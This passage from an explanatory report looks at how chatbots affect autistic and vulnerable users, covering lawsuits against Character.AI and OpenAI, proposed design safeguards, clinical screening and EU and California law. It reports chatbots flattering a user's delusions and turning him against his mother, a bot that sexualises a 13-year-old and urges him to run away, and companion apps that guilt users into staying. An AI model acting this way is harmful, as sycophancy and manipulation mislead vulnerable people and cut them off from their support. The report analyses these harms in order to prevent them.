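In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits. The filings did not disclose the terms and, according to Fortune (2026), contained no admission of liability. Associated Press (2026) reported that judges still had to approve the terms. Law360 lists the settlement news under the Texas case. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the Florida court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit after the agreement and gave the parties 90 days to finalise it or reopen the case. Companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones, so the agreements are little evidence of what caused either boy's decline.

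Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) lists the lawsuits among the company's troubles, but Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also cites a serious shortage of revenue. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't establish whether the families' claims are valid either.

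On 16 November, Smirks and Pangs signed a $10 million deal to buy the business. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sale depends on a court order that would transfer chats without asking users for consent again. The chats matter for understanding the cases as well as for privacy. J.F.'s parents had only part of his conversations. Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to see her son's final messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets, although her lawyers had reviewed them. Without a trial, independent experts may never examine either boy's full record.

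### Jacob Irwin and ChatGPT

Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI describes Jacob Irwin, then 30, as a cybersecurity professional on the autism spectrum who had used ChatGPT for work since 2023. In spring 2025, his conversations with it about physics led him to believe he had discovered how to travel faster than light. ChatGPT's replies praised the theory and told him it had survived rigorous checks, and one added, "That's not hype. That's the truth."

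Irwin came to call ChatGPT his "AI brother". When he mentioned a talk with his mother that had "grounded" him, ChatGPT replied that she had looked at him as if he were still 12. Early in the year he had sent 10 to 20 messages a day, all about work, but he sent 1,460 on 21 and 22 May. A few days later, his mother took him to hospital with symptoms of mania and psychosis. He returned to hospital several times before the end of August, and he also lost his home.

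This case has the best medical evidence of the three. According to the complaint, Irwin had no psychiatric history, and in June a psychiatrist diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". The attribution to AI is the psychiatrist's opinion, formed after the crisis. Mania itself can keep people awake and make them talk or write incessantly, so Irwin's many messages may have been partly a symptom. He had also been through a painful breakup, and a note that ChatGPT had saved about him referred to "deep depression".

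According to the complaint, Irwin did not use ChatGPT for about two months before returning to it on 26 July, but he relapsed on 28 June. If both statements are right, his delusions came back without new conversations, though ChatGPT could still have set off the illness originally. The complaint also puts his time in hospital at 63 days, but the stays it dates add up to about 53 nights.

Irwin's mother later asked ChatGPT to assess what had gone wrong, and it listed failures such as not bringing him back to reality sooner. His lawyers present this as an admission, but it is poor evidence because a model that tends to agree with users will readily produce a confession when a parent asks for one. ChatGPT's original replies to Irwin are much better evidence. They are also consistent with OpenAI's acknowledgement, quoted in the complaint, that an update that spring had made the model "overly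 supportive but disingenuous".

In a statement reported in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025), OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It added that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. In October 2025, it had announced an update that it said reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. The latest step listed in Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* was on 3 February 2026, when the case joined similar ones in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, without any decision on what happened to Irwin.

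### A boy in Britain and a man in Mexico

Some cases never go to court. The BBC interviewed the mother of an autistic 13-year-old in the UK who turned to Character.AI for friendship in October 2023 because other pupils were bullying him. The chatbot's replies were sympathetic at first, but later ones professed love, criticised his parents for restricting him and became sexually explicit. Eventually the chatbot encouraged him to run away and wrote about being together after death.

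His parents had taken him out of school by then, which got him away from the bullies but probably also from most other children his age. His mother had checked his computer several times and found nothing. His older brother discovered the messages after noticing software the boy had installed to reach the site. The BBC saw some of the messages, so its account does not rely only on the mother's memory, but the family is anonymous and Character.AI said it could not comment on the case.

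Elías López, the data analyst who practises conversation on Paradot, describes a much better outcome. He told Scientific American that he spent most of his childhood in Mexico City alone and now works night shifts, when he rarely deals with colleagues. He said the app is "like a training ground where I can feel safe" and has made him more confident with colleagues and friends. The Noora trial could not measure this kind of carry-over to real life, and the only evidence for it here is López's own impression, as the article quotes nobody who knows him.

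Catherine Lord, a clinical psychologist who specialises in autism, told the magazine that companion apps should have to pass rigorous trials, as new drugs do. Neither López's story nor the lawsuits provide evidence of that standard.

López's characters had several of the features that plaintiffs blame in the lawsuits, including flirtation and constant agreement. But he was 34, wanted to talk to people more easily and found the replies predictable. Any of these differences might have protected him. He may also have been in better health when he started, and one person's story is not enough to show which of these factors mattered.

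### How the cases came to light

Two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, brought all three lawsuits. The complaints all describe addictive and manipulative design, and some of that similarity comes from their having the same lawyers. Hundreds of people have contacted one of those lawyers, Meetali Jain, about suicides, delusions and dependency that they blame on chatbots, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). These accounts are enough to take the problem seriously, but they cannot show how common such harm is, because people who had good experiences with a chatbot have no reason to contact a lawyer, and nobody knows how many of those harmed never do.

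The cases also don't show that autism increased the risk. A search through hundreds of complaints would find some autistic users even if autism made no difference. The Bureau reports that chatbot addiction is especially common among boys and men. Boys are also diagnosed with autism more often than girls, so if a product mainly harmed boys, autistic users would be overrepresented among those harmed even if autism played no part.

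The lawyers' explanations rely little on autism. The Texas complaint attributes J.F.'s particular vulnerability to his age, and Irwin's complaint blames flattery, stored memories and humanlike replies. Autism might have mattered, for instance if it left J.F. or Setzer with fewer friends to confide in, but testing that would require comparing them with similar users who were not autistic.

The conversations are more informative about the products. Chatbots from two companies sent J.F., the British boy and Irwin messages that set them against their parents. Chatbots' support for human contact also weakened in the scripted conversations that Wei and colleagues tested. A real user can act on such a message, as J.F. apparently did when he agreed with the character that his parents would not care. Trust can shift from parents to a chatbot even while the family lives in the same house.

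All four users had people who cared about them. J.F. and Setzer had therapists, and the British boy's mother was checking his computer. But these adults did not know about the conversations. If a therapist had asked Setzer whether he talked to a chatbot, the therapist might have learned of his attachment, though Setzer might have denied it. The companies had access to the conversations, but the complaints describe no occasion on which a system passed one to a person who could help.

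## Design safeguards: narrow tasks, friction and routes back to people

Developers can change how a chatbot replies, even in conversations that parents and therapists do not know about. Researchers and users have suggested many such changes, but few have been tried with autistic people. The existing trials tested whole products, so they cannot show which feature helped.

| Measure | Main risk it addresses | Evidence with autistic users |
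|---|---|---|
| Closed tasks with checked content | Bad advice, drift into companionship | Small trials of Noora |
| User's own attempt first | Over-reliance, loss of skill | Part of Noora; only proposed for general assistants |
| Fading prompts, then a planned human conversation | Dependence, displacement | Requested by autistic adults; no chatbot trial |
| Partner who disagrees or interrupts | Practice that is too easy | Requested by autistic adults; no trial |
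| Statements of what the system cannot know | Misplaced trust | Proposal only |
| Comfort kept apart from agreement | Sycophancy | Proposal only |
| Limits on memory, persona and session length | Attachment, dependence | Proposal only |
| Notice before a model changes | Sudden loss of support | Proposal only |
| Over-reliance detector | Dependence that nobody notices | None |
| Paired tests with and without disclosure | Stereotyped advice | Tests of models; 11 autistic adults judged examples |
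| Coaching or context labels for the other person | One-sided adaptation | NeuroWise tested on neurotypical adults only |

### Closed tasks with checked content

A closed task restricts the chatbot to exercises that people have written or reviewed. Noora's results make this the best-supported measure, but a program with a fixed list of statements cannot help a user deal with a particular colleague. Noora also rejected some replies that people accepted, even though its statements had been checked.

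SocialWise is less restrictive and lets users pick a preset scene or type in their own. When they ask for feedback, the program searches a collection of therapy documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's instructions. This gives the model better material to work from, but nobody checks the feedback before the user reads it.

Tang had 34 autistic adults try at least one role-play. They rated its helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5, and all said they would recommend it. Half named reduced anxiety in real conversations as a benefit, though anyone who had done only one role-play may have had little chance to notice such a change. There was no comparison group, and nobody observed the participants talking to people.

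Keeping a chatbot off personal subjects may do little to prevent dependence. In the month-long experiment described earlier, Fang, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in dependence between personal and non-personal conversations (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). The argument for closed tasks therefore depends on whether they provide good practice.

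### Asking for the user's own attempt

Ma and colleagues propose "beneficial friction", a small deliberate effort that keeps the user thinking. Before drafting, the chatbot would ask the user to outline the task. Someone who wanted help writing to a coworker would first have to say what the coworker needed to know, and perhaps write a rough sentence. The idea draws on work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that similar obstacles can reduce over-reliance when people make decisions with AI help.

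Noora already works this way, since users must reply before they see a model answer. Nobody has tested the effect of that step alone, and a general assistant is a different case. Many of the autistic users Ma and colleagues studied turned to ChatGPT because they could not start a task, so requiring an outline first would withhold help when they need it. Asking the person overwhelmed at a public pool about their aims would also have delayed the answer they needed.

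A workable version would accept very little input, such as three words or a choice between two openings, and let the user skip the step. But if skipping takes no effort, people who are losing a skill will probably skip too. A trial should measure what users can write on a day without the chatbot and whether they like the extra step.

### Practice that leads to a person

*Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (Zohar, Benhamou and Laban, 2026) reports on a 90-minute online session in which five autistic men aged 18 to 52 were asked what a training robot should do. All five had a formal diagnosis, and one of the researchers is autistic. The men raised the fear of robots replacing people before anyone had discussed the design. One said the robot "should teach us to live without it", and another compared the right kind of help to a child's training wheels,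 which have to come off.

A chatbot could do this by fading its prompts. It might show a complete example in the first round, offer only an opening phrase in the second and give no help in the third. The last exercise would be a conversation with a person, planned before practice began. Human-led social-skills teaching already uses fading, and PEERS sets homework between sessions, but no trial has tested either feature in a chatbot for autistic adults. The five men described a robot they would like, so their answers are not evidence that it would work.

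Experiments in the general population support designing chatbots to lead users back to people. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned 296 new university students to text another student, chat with a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

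The other experiment, reported by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, was much larger. Researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but reported more loneliness, more meals alone and less time with friends and family. Because researchers assigned the groups at random, this is stronger evidence that chatbots displace human contact than a survey could provide. But Osmonbekov does not give the size of the changes, and even small ones would be detectable in a sample this large. The chatbot group was also asked to use chatbots, which may affect people differently from choosing to use them.

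Neither experiment specifically recruited autistic people, some of whom might find daily texts from a stranger tiring. Referring someone to a person they can't reach can also backfire. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a companion chatbot urged a woman to see a therapist. She answered that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A chatbot would do better to ask at the start whom the user could talk to, and to accept answers such as an online friend or a support group.

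### A partner who disagrees

The men in the robot study also wanted the robot to disagree with them. One said that because AI always agrees, "You learn that you succeed more than you'll actually succeed with other people." Another used AI only for technical tasks for this reason. The men suggested characters of different ages, backgrounds and degrees of formality, including an 80-year-old Polish man. They also wanted to practise standing by an opinion without hurting the other person.

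A developer could build a difficult practice partner by giving a simulated colleague facts and a mood that the user cannot see, along with rules for how he reacts. He might misunderstand the user's first sentence, interrupt or refuse an apology. The CARE team used similar rules to keep simulated patients realistic for trainee counsellors, but nobody has tested whether a difficult partner prepares autistic users better than an agreeable one.

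The participants proposed that users state a goal before each session, such as seeming reliable to an interviewer, so that feedback would be based on that goal rather than a general standard of good manners. They wanted the robot to interrupt for serious errors and raise minor ones at the end. They disagreed about scores, which one man rejected and another preferred.

The main drawback is distress. Someone who already expects rejection might rehearse it five times and then cancel the real conversation. Users would need to control how difficult the simulated partner is and be able to stop at once. People who have had such conversations would also need to check the rules, because a model playing an irritable colleague could easily produce a caricature.

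### What the system cannot know, and that it is not human

To discourage over-reliance, a chatbot can state the limits of its advice, for example "I have only your account, so I can't tell why he was curt." It can also say that it is not a person and has no feelings, which is meant to discourage attachment.

*Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) gives examples of rewriting chatbot replies to make them less humanlike. In one, a user says they will be back in 20 minutes. One objection to the original reply was that it implied the AI would be waiting, so the rewritten version states that it has no feelings and will respond when next prompted. Many autistic people would welcome such directness. But disclosing a chatbot's shortcomings may have the awkward side effect of increasing the user's trust in it, according to the review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*. It is probably safer for the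 chatbot to state which fact it is missing, next to the advice affected, than to say generally that it can make mistakes.

Some laws require reminders that a chatbot is not human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires companion chatbots to give one at the start of an interaction, though this opening reminder is required only once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening may therefore see only the opening reminder.

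Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study chatbots and health, doubt that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot works. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point out that people become attached to companions even when they know the companions aren't human. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge or gossip. This matches what autistic users told Ma and colleagues about not having to mask. For them, the reminder might draw attention to what attracted them to the chatbot.

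The researchers also warn that reminding lonely people that a chatbot is not human could hurt them by stressing that their only source of support is not real, and in extreme cases could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They base this warning on related research. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned users to receive reminders or not, so neither the benefit nor the harm is established. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Such studies should also compare a "not human" notice with a specific statement about missing information, and report results for autistic users separately.

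### Comfort without agreement

A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is upset without endorsing their explanation. It might tell the office worker, "That sounds like a horrible afternoon. His silence could mean several things, and I can't tell which." Ma and colleagues propose building this separation into the product, which would detect high-stakes questions, such as those about medicine or conspiracies, and switch from a sympathetic tone to checking facts.

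They have not tested the idea, and its trigger would miss many social problems. "My colleague hates me" is neither a medical claim nor a conspiracy theory, but acting on it could end a friendship. The separation would also have to apply to ordinary claims about other people's motives. Noshin and Sultana describe a simpler proposal from ChatGPT users, who wanted a visible setting for how agreeable the chatbot is. Users would then at least know they could adjust it, though the people who most need to turn it down may like it as it is.

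Removing the comfort altogether could also do harm, and a harsh chatbot does not necessarily make users more independent. One user described by Nguyen and colleagues discussed her relationship with a companion that repeatedly blamed her emotional patterns. She felt accused and told it she did not need rescuing, but she kept asking for its advice.

### Memory, persona and endings

Companion chatbots often present themselves as having needs. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Nguyen and colleagues quote a user who felt guilty for not making enough time for her companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used tactics such as guilt when users said goodbye. In a general-population sample, these tactics made people stay longer.

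*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends that companions let conversations end naturally and show no jealousy or distress when users leave. No trial has shown that this prevents dependence, but users would lose almost nothing from the change, so companies can justify it without a trial.

Chatbot memory is harder to judge because continuity between conversations strengthens attachment but also spares autistic users from explaining each time that they need literal answers. The same study recommends letting users control what the chatbot remembers. A user could then keep an instruction to avoid idioms but delete the record of a quarrel.

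Limits on session length, which some of the ChatGPT users also proposed, are less selective because they would interrupt someone planning a week's work as well as someone avoiding a friend. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 older people with cognitive impairment, based on interviews with 31 of them and the caregivers of the other 14. Protective measures helped those with severe impairment but could restrict those with mild impairment. The finding does not transfer directly to autism, but autistic people's support needs vary at least as widely. A stopping time that the user sets in advance would suit that variation better than a fixed cap, provided it never cut off someone in a crisis.

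### Notice before a model changes

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study of Replika users who felt intense loss when the company abruptly altered or ended the relationship. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after another companion app, Soulmate, closed. Neither was a study of autistic people, though many autistic people find sudden changes of routine hard.

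Before replacing a model, a company could announce the date, let users save their instructions and history, and run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks. Nobody appears to have compared users who had such notice with users who did not. The delay would keep a faulty model in use for longer, so if the old version endorses delusions, safety may justify replacing it at once, with an explanation and human support for those who need it.

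### Detecting over-reliance in conversations

These measures would affect every user. A detector would let a company limit the more intrusive ones to people who show signs of trouble. In a detailed attempt at one, Nguyen and colleagues distinguish 14 behaviours that may indicate "emotional overreliance" from 35 kinds of harm that may follow. Their term is closer in meaning to dependence than to trusting a wrong answer.

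Researchers analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing 41 that were purely role-play. Three to five people labelled each conversation message by message for 14 behaviours, and a label counted if most of them agreed. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five conversations accounted for 61% of the labelled messages. Harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

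Telling the chatbot something personal is enough to count towards the 63.2%, so the figure is not a rate of over-reliance. The researchers stress that no single behaviour shows a relationship is harmful.

They then tested whether three openly available language models could find the same behaviours. For each message, the model also received up to five messages before and after it. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found) into a score with a maximum of 1. The table gives the best result for eight of the 14 behaviours.

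| Behaviour | Messages | Conversations | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Relying on it for emotional support | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings or decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Claiming that it is uniquely understanding | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
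| Feeling less need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Returning despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Twelve behaviours met the study's standard for satisfactory detection, and two did not. Those two matter most because they come closest to displacement and dependence. The models missed every example of both, though there were only six in total. More data may not solve the problem, because a user who has stopped ringing her sister may never mention it to the chatbot.

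The successful results also overstate how well the detectors would work in use. Each figure comes from the best of 24 combinations of model and method, chosen using the same data on which it was scored. The researchers also tested the models on sets in which one message in five was a real case, a much higher share than in ordinary conversation. The best detector of reliance on chatbots for emotional support found 78% of cases, and 79% of its flags were correct. In the full collection, only 178 of 12,726 messages were such cases. With the same error rates, the detector would flag about 138 of them correctly and about 635 other messages wrongly, so more than four in five flags would be mistaken.

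That estimate may be too pessimistic, since half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately difficult. If every false alarm came from messages like those, just over half the flags would be correct. Nguyen and colleagues caution that precision in real use is unknown.

One proposal is for chatbots to act on repeated patterns and match the response to the behaviour. If a user kept handing decisions to the chatbot, it could ask for the user's own view before advising. If the user kept describing it as the only one who understands, it could bring up other sources of support. Under the proposal, more intrusive responses would need stronger evidence, and a detector alone would never justify a drastic step. The detector would also have to read people's most intimate conversations, and a company could use the resulting profiles to keep users talking.

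### Would a detector misread autistic users?

The study did not identify autistic participants, so its accuracy for them is unknown. The definitions give some idea of where errors would arise.

Writing at length about an intense interest probably won't count as any of the 14 behaviours. None of them concerns the subject or length of a conversation, and the definition of sharing private life excludes purely factual information, so four thousand words about railway signalling should not qualify. But a long message has more room for personal details, and autistic users who give the full background to a question may mention their job, health and family.

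Requests for social interpretation are a bigger problem. The category for trusting advice includes asking for the AI's assessment of a personal matter, so "Was my manager being sarcastic?" could qualify, as could much of the translation that autistic users value most. The category for letting the AI judge feelings has a similar weakness. Zohar and colleagues cite estimates that 50% to 65% of autistic adults have alexithymia, or difficulty identifying their own emotions. Someone who asks a chatbot to help name a feeling may be using it as a tool and still be placed in that category.

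Direct speech could cause both false alarms and missed problems. The model might mistake "You are wrong again. Answer the question" for the anger of a hurt friend, although the definitions exclude frustration with technical failures. It might also miss a serious problem in a flat statement such as "The app was down, so I did not go to work", which contains no emotional language.

Waiting for a repeated pattern would filter out random mistakes, but it would not help a person whose normal way of writing sets off the same false alarm every day. Before using such a detector, a company should test it on conversations donated by autistic adults, include autistic people among those who label them, and compare its rates of false alarms and missed cases with those for other users.

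### Paired tests before release

Developers could repeat the Virginia Tech audit before each release, comparing the model's recommendations with and without a statement that the user is autistic.

The two sets of answers need not be identical. A user who mentions autism may want plainer wording or a note about noise, and penalizing every difference would remove useful adaptation. The warning sign is a different recommendation when nothing else about the situation has changed. Autistic reviewers could then judge whether the difference makes sense. The dilemmas should include users who clearly want to go to the party, and some should run over many messages.

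This kind of test is free for users and requires no personal data. However, a developer can train a model to pass questions the developer already knows, so outsiders should write some of them and keep them private.

### Sharing the work of adapting

With most safeguards, the autistic person still has to do the practising. *NeuroWise*, the program with the disrupted pizza night scenario, coaches the neurotypical partner instead. A language model sorts each of the user's messages into categories such as validation, pressure or offering options, and fixed rules then raise or lower the stress level of Alex, the simulated autistic partner. The program shows explanations and suggested replies only when that level rises sharply.

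The researchers randomly assigned 30 neurotypical adults to NeuroWise or to the same conversation without the coaching. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with two statements on a seven-point scale, including that most communication problems would disappear if autistic people followed typical social rules. Agreement fell by 0.63 with NeuroWise and rose by 0.30 without it, a statistically significant difference. The rise should concern anyone who builds simulations of autistic people, because one difficult conversation with no explanation may have made participants more inclined to blame autistic people.

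NeuroWise users also finished in a median of eight turns, compared with 11. Alex's final stress level was no different, so they reached a similar point sooner. But they could see the stress level and were partly learning what changed it. No autistic people took part in the NeuroWise study. For *NeuroBridge*, an autistic advisory board at least vetted the scenarios.

Ma and colleagues suggest a form of two-way translation for real messages, in which a chatbot could leave an autistic person's wording alone and add a label for the reader, explaining for instance that directness signals honesty and not aggression. The writer would keep their own voice, which automated masking takes away. But a label may reveal that the writer is autistic, and it may be wrong if the writer is in fact angry, so the writer should approve each label before it is sent. No one has yet tested the idea, and it depends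 on the reader taking the label seriously.

### Redesigning one rehearsal

Suppose the office worker is autistic and asks a general assistant to play her curt colleague the night before she speaks to him. In an open-ended chat, he might accept her apology at once. She feels relieved, tries a few variations and is still typing at midnight. A redesigned session could go like this:

1. **Goal and facts.** The program asks what she wants from the conversation, and she types, "I want to know if he's annoyed with me." It asks her to separate what she saw from what she suspects, then tells her that it cannot know his reasons.
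2. **The real conversation.** She chooses when and where to speak to him, or decides to send a message instead. She also names someone she could tell about it afterwards.
3. **Her own opening.** She writes a first sentence before the program suggests anything. If she is stuck, she can ask for two or three words to start with.
4. **An unpredictable partner.** In the first round the colleague had a migraine and barely remembers the meeting. In the second he is annoyed and interrupts. She does not know in advance which version she will get, but she can lower the difficulty or stop.
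5. **Feedback on her goal.** The program tells her whether she found out what she wanted to know. It does not mark her down for being direct or for saying "me too".
6. **Less help, then an end.** The third round has no hints. The program then closes the exercise, reminds her of the time she chose and does not invite her to stay.
7. **Afterwards.** If she returns, it asks what he actually said. If she did not speak to him, it offers a smaller step, such as asking him a routine work question, before any more rehearsal. It deletes the conversation unless she asks to keep it.

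Noora partly supports the third step, and the five men in the robot study asked for versions of several others, but the full sequence is untested. A trial could randomly assign autistic adults who have a difficult conversation coming up to this version or to an ordinary chatbot, then record whether the conversation took place and ask both people how it went. Some participants may decide after the first step to leave the colleague alone. If they are still content with that decision a month later, researchers should not count it as a failure.

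## Oversight: families, clinicians, companies and law

Even well-designed rehearsal with a chatbot needs outside oversight, because someone has to notice if a user stops going out, and someone has to be able to make a company change a harmful product. Relatives and clinicians have the best chance of noticing, but they rarely see the conversations. Regulators can compel companies to act, though many of their newest rules protect only children.

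### What professional guidance would involve

Catherine Lord wants companion apps to pass trials like those for new drugs. She worries that isolated people will become more isolated if they use chatbots without a trained therapist's guidance, though she told Scientific American that the problem is "not the inherent content of the AI". Lynn Koegel, who led the Noora trial, also wants an expert in the room to check that the program builds communication skills. She is open to the idea that lonely people might one day feel more fulfilled from talking to AI at home, but her goal is still success in real-life situations.

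A therapist could help the office worker decide what she wants from her colleague, read one rehearsal with her permission and point out advice likely to backfire. At the next appointment, the therapist could ask what the colleague actually said. The counsellor who reviewed GPT-4's workplace advice for Jang and colleagues noticed that its plan for requesting accommodations did not cover what to do if the request was refused. Her review took only about 14 minutes per worker. But no published trial, including Noora's, appears to have compared supervised with unsupervised practice.

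### Asking patients about chatbots

A therapist cannot guide chatbot use that a patient never mentions, and Sewell Setzer never mentioned his to his therapist. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) suggests questions that mental health clinicians can add to an ordinary interview.

| Part | Sample question | What an autistic patient's answer could reveal |
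|---|---|---|
| AI use | "Which AI tools do you use?" | Whether the product is a coach, a companion or a general assistant |
| Why | "What needs does AI meet that other resources do not?" | Whether the person wants help with wording, a rest from masking, or company |
| Attachment | "What is it like when you are unable to use AI?" | Dependence |
| Reality and risk | "Has AI changed your beliefs or treatment decisions?" | Over-reliance on wrong or dangerous advice |
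| Effect on functioning | "How, if at all, has using AI influenced your relationships?" | Displacement, or more contact with people |

The first part also covers how often patients use AI and what private information they give it, including information about other people. In the fourth part, clinicians ask whether the patient has discussed suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. If so, clinicians should carry out a standard risk assessment, because AWARE cannot measure that risk.

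Hudon and colleagues do not treat heavy use or a preference for AI as a sign of illness in itself. Their example entry for a patient's file describes someone who uses ChatGPT for one to two hours a day, partly for emotional support. This person feels understood by it, does not prefer it to people and copes better with anxiety. The next clinician would learn little from a note that said only "uses ChatGPT".

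Some of the questions may not suit autistic patients. Someone who has difficulty identifying emotions may have no answer to "How would you describe your relationship with AI?" They might find it easier to say what they did the last time the app was down, or whom they messaged last week. Hudon and colleagues based the framework's five parts on their own reading of the research, and they state that nobody has validated it and it is not a screening tool. For now, clinicians can reasonably use it to start a conversation, but they should not score patients on their answers.

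### Advice for families

ASERT, the Pennsylvania autism service, advises caregivers to explore chatbots with the person they support and to talk without judgement about how and why that person uses them. They can also check the privacy settings together and agree on what is safe to share. ASERT suggests using a chatbot to practise self-advocacy before an appointment, as a supplement to professional support.

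Open conversation has an advantage over secret checks and blocked apps, which failed in two of the families described earlier. A teenager who expects to lose his phone has a reason to hide what is on it. But nobody has tested whether talking openly works better, and a child in danger may need firmer action.

One of ASERT's warning signs for caregivers, that someone chooses the chatbot even when other people are present, is ambiguous. An autistic person who does this at a crowded family party may be taking a break from the noise, and might otherwise have gone home. The same behaviour at a quiet dinner with a close friend would be more worrying.

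### Supervision and adults' choices

Autistic adults usually have the same right as other adults to use a chatbot without telling their families. Some have good reason to keep it private. The worker who found it risky to discuss her job with her mother might stop asking for help altogether if her mother could read her questions to the chatbot. An adult who wants support could instead choose one trusted person and agree with them in advance on what should prompt a call, such as two missed days of work.

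Requiring every user to have a therapist would also exclude people who cannot get one, including many who turned to a chatbot for that reason. Lord's comparison with drugs is persuasive for a product sold as a treatment. But if regulators kept coaching chatbots off the market until trials had finished, many people would keep using a general assistant, whose advice no clinician has checked. It makes most sense to offer professional guidance rather than require it, and to try harder to reach people who are in crisis or who cannot easily judge a chatbot's advice themselves.

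### What companies have promised

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT and turn off its memory. In November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. These measures depend on age, so an autistic 19-year-old gets the same product as any other adult.

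OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance are more relevant to adults. The company uses the term for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. In October 2025, it reported results from more than 1,000 difficult test conversations. According to the company's automated grading, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and said it would include emotional reliance in its standard tests of future models.

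The improvement is large, but OpenAI chose the conversations, defined what counted as a good reply and built the grader. It published no separate results for autistic users. Like the audits described earlier, the test measures the chatbot's replies, not their effect on users. A company that sets its own standard can also lower it later, which is one reason for legislation.

### The European Union's ban on exploiting disability

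The EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025, and Article 5(1)(b) of the Act explicitly mentions disability. DLA Piper (2025) lists its conditions, all of which must hold:

- The AI system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour.
- The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

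The Act uses the definition of disability from an earlier EU law. The definition covers long-term impairments that combine with barriers in society to hinder a person's participation. It does not require a diagnosis, and many autistic people meet it.

The ban applies to coaching chatbots, companions and general assistants alike. It covers the company that sells a system and any organisation that uses one, such as a clinic. National market surveillance authorities enforce it, and anyone can complain to them, including an autistic user or a self-advocacy group. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcing the Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

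The European Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. Because the fines are high, it wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. According to Inside Privacy, the distortion must also go beyond "lawful persuasion".

Suppose a companion app displays messages begging an autistic man to stay whenever he says goodbye, and he starts missing his weekly chess club. The first condition, that the app exploits his disability, is the difficult one to meet. Freshfields explains that exploiting a disability means objectively making use of it in a harmful way. If the app shows every user the same kind of messages, the company could argue that it makes no use of his autism.

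A complaint under Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulation of anyone, might be easier to win. The Commission says this ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, for example when a system learned the technique from its training data. But the ban requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. Researchers have found that link hard to establish even with hundreds of participants. An authority could act more easily on an extreme case with saved messages than on a slow loss of friends.

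Stereotyped advice would be even harder to bring under the ban. A general assistant that tells autistic users to skip parties may influence their decisions, but missing one party is not significant harm. Any harm would probably build up as users repeatedly stayed home.

The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to COBALT, the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. These duties do not stop a companion chatbot from encouraging attachment if the user knows it is a program.

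### California's two chatbot laws

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that give humanlike responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and some video game characters and voice assistants.

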